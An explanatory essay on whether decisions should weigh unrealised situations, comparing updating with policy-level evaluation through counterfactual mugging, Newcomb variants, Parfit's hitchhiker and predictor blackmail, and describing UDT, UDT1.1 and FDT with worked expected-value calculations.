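# Should a decision take account of situations that did not occur?

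## What does it mean to let a situation that did not occur count in a decision?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, firm or computer program) should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. Most agents learn something before they choose, and the usual advice is to revise their probabilities accordingly and then take the act with the highest expected utility. Possibilities that the evidence has ruled out get probability zero, so they no longer affect the calculation.

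Some philosophers and computer scientists think that situations that did not occur should sometimes count in a decision. Suppose someone has just lost an unenforceable bet on a coin toss. Paying brings no further benefit, so once the person takes the result into account, it is simply a loss. But the other side accepted the bet only because it expected this person to pay after losing, and the person would have gained from that expectation if the coin had landed the other way. The general question, applied to this case, is whether that possible win gives the person any reason to pay now. Stating the general question precisely requires some terms.

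### Two rules for choosing

A *situation* is one complete way things might be when the agent chooses, including what the agent observes. Before observing anything, the agent gives each situation s a probability P(s), and these probabilities are its *prior*. An observation o excludes every situation in which the agent would have observed something else. *Updating* means replacing P(s) with P(s | o), the probability of s given o. This sets the probability of each excluded situation to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. An *unrealised situation* is one that the agent thought possible beforehand and now knows did not occur.

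With U(s, a) for the utility of doing act a in situation s, the usual advice is to choose the act a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | o) · U(s, a).

This is *situation-level evaluation*. The alternative ranks policies. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, so with two acts and two possible observations there are four policies, and with two acts and ten observations there are 1,024. *Policy-level evaluation* chooses the policy π that maximises

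Σₛ P(s) · U(s, π)

and then performs whatever act that policy assigns to the observation the agent has in fact made. The second sum contains the prior and no o. For that reason theories that choose in this way go by the name *updateless*: the observation serves to look up an act in a policy already chosen, and has no part in choosing the policy.

### Why the two rules usually agree

The rules look further apart than they mostly are. Suppose that the payoff in each situation depends only on the act the agent performs in that situation. Then U(s, π) is just U(s, π(o)), where o is the observation that s contains and π(o) is the act that π assigns to it. Now sort the situations by observation, and write P(s) as P(o) · P(s | o). The policy sum becomes

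Σₒ P(o) · [ Σₛ P(s | o) · U(s, π(o)) ].

Each observation has its own bracket, and the agent controls only the act π(o) in the bracket for o. The agent can therefore choose the policy one observation at a time. The factor P(o) multiplies every option for that observation by the same number, so it cannot change which is best, and maximising what remains inside the bracket is the situation-level rule. Statisticians use this result routinely. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same derivation, with losses in place of utilities, to show that the best complete decision function can be found by minimising expected loss separately for each set of data.

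(One qualification: if the prior gives an observation probability zero, its bracket vanishes from the sum, and every act there does equally well by the policy-level rule. This matters more than it seems to, since some of the disputed cases involve observations that the best policy makes impossible.)

For example, suppose a card is equally likely to be red or black. The agent sees a signal of the card's colour that is correct 80% of the time, whichever colour the card is. The agent then guesses the colour, winning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

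| Policy | From the signal "red" | From the signal "black" | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess what the signal names | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Always guess red | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always guess black | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Guess the opposite of the signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each signal comes up half the time, so following it adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to a policy's expected payoff, and guessing against it adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that waits, sees "red" and updates gives red a probability of 0.8. It expects 0.8 from guessing red and 0.2 from guessing black, so it guesses red, as the best policy requires.

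The policy sum includes the situations with the other signal. They add 0.4 or 0.1, depending on what the agent would do there, but they add the same amount whichever colour it names here, so they cannot affect the choice. Counting an unrealised situation, in the sense that people argue about, means letting it affect the choice.

### How the split can fail

The derivation assumed that the payoff in a situation depends only on the act performed there, which is not true of every decision problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that breaks this assumption. Alice draws a High or a Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob faces penalties that make it best for him to state what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. Suppose she draws Low. Showing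 the card costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents even if Bob stays at p = 0.5. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Hiding both cards costs 25 cents on average, and each of the other three policies costs 50 cents. Her payoff with the High card depends on what she would do with the Low one, so no bracket in the derivation contains just one of her choices. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a much-discussed case in which a predictor tosses a coin. After one result it asks the agent for money, and after the other it would have paid the agent only if it expected the agent to comply with that request.

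The split also fails when the agent's policy affects how likely the agent is to face a given situation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a trading program and a blackmailer who has read its source code and can predict it perfectly. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million, so situation-level evaluation favours paying. As a policy, paying still loses $100 million, but refusing loses nothing because the blackmailer never releases the virus. The fixed P(s) in the policy sum must therefore be replaced by a probability that depends on π. Updating on the demand hides this dependence because it takes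 for granted that the agent is in that situation.

In the remaining kind of case, the same observation occurs at several moments or to several people. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs, neither of which can affect the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both programs observe the same thing, so any policy fixes both acts, and cooperating yields 2 while defecting yields 1. A player who instead treats the other's act as fixed, with probability p of cooperation, expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that cannot remember whether it has passed this point before is in a similar position with respect to itself at other times. Even P(s | o) does not fully describe such an agent's state of mind, because a single situation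 contains o more than once and the agent may also wonder which occurrence this is.

According to the Arbital entry *Updateless decision theories*, ordinary theories suit problems where the payoff depends only on what an agent does given the input it actually received, while updateless theories are built for problems where the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any input. Soares and Fallenstein claim that wherever the two methods differ, agents who choose policies outperform agents who update first. They argue that a policy-chooser can always adopt the policy an updating agent would have followed, but not the reverse. This is correct if performance means expected value under the prior, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks an agent should stop measuring performance that way after seeing the demand or the Low card.

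### Cause or evidence, and whether to update

These cases all involve dependence, whether of a payoff on a disposition, a prediction on a policy, or one program's act on its twin's. Philosophers already disagreed about what such dependence is, and they mostly argue over Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

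| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent can't change what is already in the boxes, so CDT recommends taking both, which is better by $1,000 in either column. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things are, which here is taking one box. CDT weights the possible contents s of the box by P(s), and EDT weights them by P(s | a), where a is the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to a seemingly harmless modelling choice about whether the states in a decision table must be causally independent of the acts or probabilistically independent of them.

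Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, calculate the expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem for a predictor that errs 1% of the time. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), starting from even odds that the opaque box is full, taking one is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. EDT favours one box at any error rate below 49.95%, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss, while CDT favours both boxes at every error rate.

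One-boxers point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that the problem simply rewards irrationality, and some add that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act itself remains irrational. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem for EDT in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so that stroking a kitten is a sign of infection but does not cause it. EDT advises against stroking the kitten, even though abstaining gives up a pleasure and does nothing to cure an infection. They also cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

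Whether to choose a policy or an act is a separate question from whether to one-box, as Newcomb's problem shows. In the standard version, the agent sees the same thing whatever the opaque box holds. With only one possible observation, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and updating on the observation makes no difference, yet CDT and EDT still disagree about whether to one-box.

The reverse can happen too. Everitt and colleagues let the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent that has looked takes both boxes. If it saw the million, its options are worth $1,001,000 and $1,000,000; if it saw an empty box, $1,000 and $0. Its choice can no longer be news about contents that it already knows. But evaluate whole policies evidentially, before the look, and "look, then take one box" is worth $990,000 while "look, then take both" is worth $11,000. The theory of evidence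 is the same in both calculations and only the updating differs. (The sequential EDT agents in that paper may adopt only plans that they would still follow when the time came, so they decline to look.)

CDT also comes in both forms. Soares and Fallenstein construct a version that ranks policies by their causal effects, and an agent following it refuses to pay a blackmailer whom an ordinary CDT agent would pay. The agent still pays if the blackmailer makes his prediction by studying its original code, because the agent now choosing cannot causally affect the copy he reasons about. Choosing policies settles whether to update but leaves open what a policy can influence. Updateless decision theory (UDT), due to Wei Dai, and functional decision theory (FDT), due to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, specify both, and their account of influence differs from those of CDT and EDT.

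### Imagining another act, imagining another observation

Every theory of choice involves things that do not happen. An agent that takes two boxes has compared that with taking one, an act it never performs. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish such *action counterfactuals* from *observation counterfactuals*, in which one imagines having seen something else. Situation-level evaluation needs only the first kind, because the agent holds fixed what it has seen and asks what would follow from each thing it might do. Policy-level evaluation needs both, since Alice, holding the Low card, must also work out how she would fare with the High one. So an opponent of policy-level evaluation has to object to imagined observations in particular, not to counterfactual reasoning as such.

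Action counterfactuals are already difficult to evaluate. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the expected utility conditional on taking it is zero divided by zero. A program that reasons by searching for proofs can even end up taking the $5. It can prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and take the $5 because of that proof. Taking the $5 makes the statement true, because in logic an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. This difficulty does not involve any unrealised observation, and a situation-level reasoner faces it as much as any other.

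Observation counterfactuals have a different requirement. To ask what it would have done on seeing another card, an agent must already have considered that card possible and given it a probability. This is trivial in a game with two cards. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might meet, and an agent smaller than the world it lives in will keep encountering possibilities to which its prior never assigned a probability.

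## In which cases does the best policy require a bad act in the situation at hand?

An act is bad in the situation at hand if some other act has a higher expected value given everything the agent now knows. The best policy can still include such an act when the loss in one situation secures a gain in another, and the gain is larger than the loss after both are weighted by their prior probabilities. The link between the two situations is usually someone who forecasts how the agent would behave. The standard examples use dollar amounts and assume that utility is proportional to money.

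### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega predicts perfectly and never lies. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the toss.

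The agent has one thing to decide, whether to pay after tails, so there are two policies. Before the toss, paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, the first term disappears, and paying is worth −$100 while refusing is still worth $0. Omega asks payers and refusers alike, so the agent's policy has no influence on whether it receives the request. The policy affects only what would have happened after heads.

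Nesov built the case so that the ordinary reasons for paying do not apply. The deal will never come up again, so paying cannot earn a useful reputation, and nothing else in the world depends on the payment. He also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. He stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches, so the agent cannot justify paying the $100 as a way to benefit a real counterpart in another branch.

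The agent also had no chance to bind itself. Nesov points out that if it had known of the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay Omega. After tails, it would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so situation-level evaluation would favour paying. People on both sides generally accept that signing would have been sensible, but they disagree about what an agent should do if it never had that chance.

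One reader of the post offered a more everyday version. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets remain, and one of them is the winner. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several people in the discussion thought you should pay, but others pointed out that you and the neighbour will go on dealing with each other. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him. Intuitions about the neighbour may therefore depend on features that Nesov removed.

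Omega does not need to be perfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, for payers and refusers alike, and rewards any refuser it mistakes for a payer. The two policies are then worth:

- paying: 0.5 × q × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000q − 50
- refusing: 0.5 × (1 − q) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000q

Paying is better when 10,000q exceeds 5,050, that is, when q is above 50.5%. If Omega sometimes overlooks a payer but never rewards a refuser, paying is better whenever Omega recognises more than 1% of payers. The thresholds also depend on the stakes. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a mugging for $1 with a possible reward of $10, which raises the 50.5% threshold to 55%.

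A common argument for paying is that, before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays after tails. One commenter argued that being that sort of person simply means paying when tails comes up. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so there is no longer an even chance of anything. The first argument shows that the disposition is worth having. It needs a further premise to show that acting on the disposition is rational after the toss, and people who refuse to pay reject that premise.

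Whether paying is the best policy also depends on the prior. The discussion of Nesov's post includes a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let r be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega, with Omega appearing otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950 × (1 − r) and refusing is worth 10,000r, so paying is the better policy only if r is below about 33%. Some commenters replied that in Nesov's case the agent has actually met Omega and has no sign of No-mega. But an updateless agent cannot use the meeting to revise its probabilities. To justify paying, it has to argue that meeting Omega was considerably more likely than meeting No-mega even beforehand.

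### Earlier versions

Similar cases existed before Nesov's. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem that uses two simulations of the agent, and argued that it is rational to forgo the $1,000 even when the large box is empty. Drescher later compared this case with Nesov's. He said that in both, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one it would have received if a random event had gone differently, even though the agent knows how the event turned out. He and Nesov both used the original probabilities of the coin toss, and both found paying easier to defend if the coin was quantum and the many-worlds interpretation was true.

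Drescher thought Nesov's case was better than his own. It needs only one simulation, and Omega tells the agent how the coin landed, whereas Drescher's agent has to work it out. He also described his own argument as less formal than Nesov's.

In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported another version, which he got from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, travellers in ancient Greece meet either a beggar or a god. The god gives a gold coin to exactly those travellers who would have given the beggar a penny. A selfish traveller who meets a beggar seems to have no reason to give, yet a plan that includes giving is better unless gods are extremely rare. Von Korff added that if people could get food in no other way, the generous would visibly prosper and generosity would spread. That is plausible, but only if the meetings are frequent. Over many days the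 traveller who gives actually ends up richer, unlike someone who meets Omega once and loses the toss.

### The high/low card game

The card game from Demski and Garrabrant supports the same verdict without a being as odd as Omega. Alice loses p² dollars if Bob puts the probability of a High card at p. Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If he thinks the probability of a High card is b, he expects to lose b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². This is smallest at p = b, so he does best to report his true belief.

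If Bob can work out how Alice thinks, her four policies cost her the following amounts.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Alice's average loss is the same under the last three policies because each lets Bob learn which card she has, directly or by inference. As long as Bob reasons correctly, his belief p averages 0.5 over the two cards whatever Alice does. The average of p² is therefore 0.25 plus the variance of p, so her average loss grows with how much Bob's belief varies between the cards. If she hides both cards, his belief stays at 0.5 and the variance is zero.

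When Alice has a Low card, she does better to show it, whatever Bob expects. But a policy of hiding Low cards is better on average than a policy of showing them. Hiding them costs her 25 cents when her card is Low and saves her 75 cents when it is High, for an average gain of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 25 cents. The Low card corresponds to tails in the mugging, and Bob corresponds to Omega.

Garrabrant likes this version because Alice creates the problem herself by wanting to keep a secret. In everyday life, someone might refuse to confirm or deny even a false rumour, so that their silence reveals nothing when a rumour is true. Most such people deal with the same audience repeatedly, so reputation can explain their behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant rule out that explanation by having Alice play only once, with Bob in the next room where he cannot see her expression.

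The result still depends on Bob having some ability to work out Alice's policy, though he can be much worse at this than Omega. If he estimated 0.5 for every hidden card, whatever her policy, she could show Low cards, hide High ones and lose only 12.5 cents on average. Suppose instead that Bob works out her policy with probability t and otherwise stays at 0.5. Showing Low cards then costs her an average of 0.125 + 0.375t dollars, so hiding both is the better policy only when t is above one third.

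### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, unlike in the mugging and the card game, the agent's policy affects which situation it ends up in. Both boxes are clear. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million, and is empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is not, which is worth

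0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But an agent who sees the million would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and should do so under both standard theories, as Casper notes. As in the mugging, the predictor can be quite poor, since the one-boxing policy has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above about 50.03%.

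In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer but agrees with causal decision theorists that their choice is irrational. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as judging how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how well it turns out for the agent, and by that measure one-boxing is more rational than two-boxing.

Schwarz compares two acts by the same person in front of the same boxes, while one-boxers compare two kinds of people, who mostly face different boxes, and add that the boxes differ because the people do. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so we cannot tell from the incomes which one measures rationality.

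The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a more natural case of the same kind. A traveller is stranded in the desert with no cash. A selfish driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive. Once he is safely in town, she can't make him pay, and paying would only lose him money. A traveller who chooses by situation-level evaluation will therefore not pay. The driver can tell this, so she leaves him in the desert.

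Casper calls this case isomorphic to the transparent boxes, and a numerical example shows why. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000 and the driver reads people correctly 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Each value is $1,000 less than its counterpart in the transparent boxes, $990,010 and $11,000. Reaching town corresponds to seeing the million, and keeping the fare to taking the second box.

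People sympathise more with paying in the hitchhiker case than with taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but this may be partly due to promise-keeping and gratitude. A traveller who has promised to pay has a moral reason to keep his word, and most people would feel grateful to someone who had saved their lives. The puzzle is about a purely selfish traveller, who has neither reason. Casper's only criterion is which decision theory a utility maximiser would want to commit to in advance, and he rejects the standard theories on that basis. The traveller in the desert would certainly commit to paying. But someone who thinks rationality concerns the choice made in town will not accept this criterion.

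A small change to the transparent boxes makes the policy look worse. In this version, the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. At 99% accuracy, the best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. In the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the agent sees that the large box is empty, takes only that box, and leaves $1,000 behind. The much-debated Bomb case has the same design, but the agent dies instead of losing $1,000.

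### Refusing a blackmailer

An agent following the best policy pays Omega and the driver, but refuses to pay a blackmailer who can predict its response. For the trading program in Soares and Fallenstein, refusing is the bad act once the virus is out, because it costs at least $50 million more than paying. The best policy differs between these cases because being known to pay attracts a reward from Omega but a threat from the blackmailer.

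With a perfect predictor, the best policy includes a bad act that the program will never have to perform. If the blackmailer makes mistakes, the program may have to refuse and suffer the damage. Suppose he misjudges payers and refusers equally often, with probability e, and releases the virus whenever he expects payment. If the virus does exactly $150 million in damage, a refuser loses $150e million on average and a payer loses $100 × (1 − e) million. Refusing is better when e is below 40%. At an error rate of 1%, the refuser expects to lose $1.5 million and the payer $99 million.

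That $1.5 million is an average. One refuser in a hundred still has the virus released, and loses $150 million when paying $100 million would have prevented it. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect and risk-averse blackmailer, so their program never takes this loss. A program facing a fallible blackmailer has to be prepared to refuse and take the larger loss.

Soares and Fallenstein also point out that a CDT agent, although it would pay when facing the demand itself, would build a program that refuses if it were deciding what sort to send into such a world. (Their other blackmail case, a forerunner of what is now known as XOR blackmail, turns on the difference between causes and evidence.)

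### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a writer who uses the name Cousin_it independently proposed a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Either way, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the *other* result. With a perfect predictor, the four policies have the following payoffs.

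| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gets its name from treating the agent after heads and the agent after tails as two players. Each can spend $100 to give the other $10,000. An agent that has seen heads may reason that its reward depends on what it would have done after tails, which it can no longer control, so paying only costs it $100. It would reason the same way after tails, so it gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that always pays gets $9,900 either way.

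This argument is stronger than the one from the mugging because it does not rely on an average. The payer does better than the refuser however the coin lands, so even someone who cares only about the actual result has reason to object to the refuser's reasoning. Leong thinks the case refutes the principle that an agent making a decision should consider only the branches of reality consistent with what it knows.

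This does not imply that the agent should pay in the original mugging. An agent that has seen heads can think, "I decide both cases by the same reasoning, so if I pay now, I would have paid after tails, and Omega will have predicted that and will give me $10,000." The agent expects to receive the money in the actual world, just as a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program expects the other to cooperate if it does. It can therefore pay even if it updates on the coin and doesn't care about its counterpart after tails. In the original mugging, the same agent would gain no actual money by paying, so it could consistently refuse.

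Leong has accepted that paying in his case does not commit anyone to paying in the mugging. He suggested breaking the symmetry, for instance by charging $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that the agent cannot infer one response from the other just by assuming it is consistent. A payer would still gain $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. Whether this change helps depends on whether the difference in price influences the agent's reasoning. If it does not, the agent can still infer one decision from the other. If it does, the agent loses its selfish argument for paying and would need to evaluate whole policies to get the $9,800.

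### Who receives the gain

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a distinction that sorts these cases. In what Demski calls *all-upside* cases, choosing by policy is better for the agent in the very situation it is in. In *mixed-upside* cases, the gain goes to other possible selves, in whose existence the agent no longer believes. With perfect predictors, the cases divide like this:

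| Case | The bad act | Who has the gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Leave $1,000 beside the million | The agent, who has the million | All-upside |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver in town | The agent, who is out of the desert | All-upside |
| Predictor blackmail | Refuse once the virus is out | The agent, who never gets the demand | All-upside |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Pay $100 | The agent, who gets $10,000 | All-upside |
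| Counterfactual mugging | Pay $100 after tails | The agent's counterpart after heads | Mixed-upside |
| Card game | Hide a Low card | Alice's counterpart with a High card | Mixed-upside |

The line between all-upside and mixed-upside cases is less sharp than it looks in the table. One commenter on Demski's post argued that the gains go to different possible selves in all-upside cases as well. A hitchhiker who refuses in town does not end up worse off there than one who pays. If the driver was infallible, his refusing means that he was never in town, and a different version of him suffers in the desert. On this account, the agent in an all-upside case can prevent its situation from arising by choosing differently, whereas the loser in the mugging will face Omega whatever it does. According to a reply in the same discussion, which put the point in terms of commitments, an all-upside policy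 definitely improves things by ruling out some possible worlds, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble.

Errors by the predictor make the distinction even less clear. If a program refuses a blackmailer and the virus is released anyway, it is $50 million worse off than if it had paid. The benefit of its policy goes to the 99 programs in 100 that never received a demand, so the case is mixed-upside for the program that did. The same is true for an agent that must take an empty box because the predictor made an error.

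Mixed-upside cases are the harder test because the defender of paying has fewer actual benefits to cite. Every hitchhiker whom the infallible driver brings to town pays and has survived. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the payer ends up with more money. But the agent that pays Omega after tails is $100 poorer, and nobody in the actual world is richer for it. It has done better only in expectation, calculated from a prior that it has since had reason to revise. As Demski says, the claim that paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on that prior, and someone with a different one can reject it. An agent that had thought heads less than 1% likely would have had no reason to accept Nesov's deal even before the toss.

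These cases also separate theories that otherwise agree. Demski notes that one can construct a decision theory that gets the all-upside cases right and still refuses to pay the mugger, but thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would pay the mugger and get the all-upside cases wrong. So someone can accept the verdict on the hitchhiker and reject the one on counterfactual mugging, and an argument that supports only the first does not settle the second. Demski suggests using two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases exactly and another that gives weaker guarantees for mixed-upside ones. The reason is a difficulty that arises when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some very large number is prime. An agent could have worked out the answer beforehand, so it is unclear how much calculation its prior should already include.

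## How do theories that choose whole policies reach their answers?

So far, finding the best policy has meant listing every policy and averaging each one's payoffs under the prior. That works for one coin and one request, but a decision theory needs a general procedure that takes a description of the world and an observation and returns an act. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are the best-known procedures that aim to give the policy-level answers. Both include a step that nobody has fully specified.

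### UDT in its original form

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program, S, that has to make a choice. S receives an input X, a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It also has a list of world-programs, each a complete description of how the world might be. Any world that contains the agent runs S as one of its parts. In the simplest case, S's preferences consist of a probability for each world and a utility for whatever might happen there. These probabilities are the prior, and S never revises them.

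When X arrives, S considers each possible Y and estimates what would happen, in all the worlds, if it returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with X will get Y back. If a predictor uses a different program that always gives the same answers as S, that program will return Y too. S can't be certain of all these consequences, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms beliefs about them by some method he leaves open. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes these beliefs as M(X, Y, E), the probability that the worlds would have the histories E if S returned Y on input X. S then returns the Y that maximises

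Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the coin toss as its input. (His Omega asks for money after heads, but the labels here follow Nesov's version, where Omega asks after tails.) The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. If it lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying leaves the agent with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The difference is the $4,950 from before, and S computes it after receiving the input "tails". The heads world still counts because Omega's prediction there depends on what S returns for that input.

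*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. The program S need not work through every world to do this. If nothing in a world depends on what S returns for input X, that world adds the same amount to the value of every output, so S can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

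Dai shows that the procedure can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The policy with the best average score over every possible order of the balls is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn. That is 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were red. An agent that updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

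### Two copies and a repair

In 2010 Dai found a fault in his own theory. Suppose Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. Both copies run S, one with input 1 and the other with input 2.

To evaluate A, copy 1 needs to know what returning A on input 1 implies about S's output on input 2. If it implies A there too, then by symmetry returning B implies B, and both options are worth nothing. If we assume instead that returning A implies that the other copy returns B, then returning B implies that the other returns A, and both options are worth $10. If S breaks this tie alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing, which contradicts the assumption.

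Dai's repair, UDT1.1, evaluates whole maps from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a map f in place of X and Y, and the program finds the f that maximises

Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

It looks up f(X) only after it has chosen the map f. In the example there are four maps. Two give both copies the same choice and earn nothing. The other two, "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2", earn $10 for each copy. The tie between them does no harm, because neither copy has used its number yet. Both therefore do the same calculation, break the tie in the same way and arrive at the same map.

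Some readers doubted that the theory needed repairing, because an agent of the original kind would get the money if its mathematical intuition came with the assumption that S returns A on 1 and B on 2. Others called this cheating, and they seem to be right, since the designer has solved the coordination problem and put the solution into the one component whose workings Dai left open. UDT1.1 needs only the payoffs and a fixed way of breaking ties.

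Dai's original updateless decision theory (UDT) already did without updating, but it still chose one output at a time, whereas UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing global policies to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and they consider cohesive decision theory, which the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, similar to Dai's theory. Anthropic decision theory later applied the approach to cases where the number of observers is uncertain.

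### FDT and the visible million

FDT grew out of an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summed it up as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. In 2017 he and Soares presented FDT using causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. To *intervene* on a variable, written do(·), is to set its value by hand, cut the arrows leading into it and work out what changes downstream. CDT intervenes on the agent's act. FDT adds a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to every place where something runs or predicts that function, and intervenes there. On seeing x, an FDT agent takes the act a that maximises

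E[ U | do(FDT(x) = a) ].

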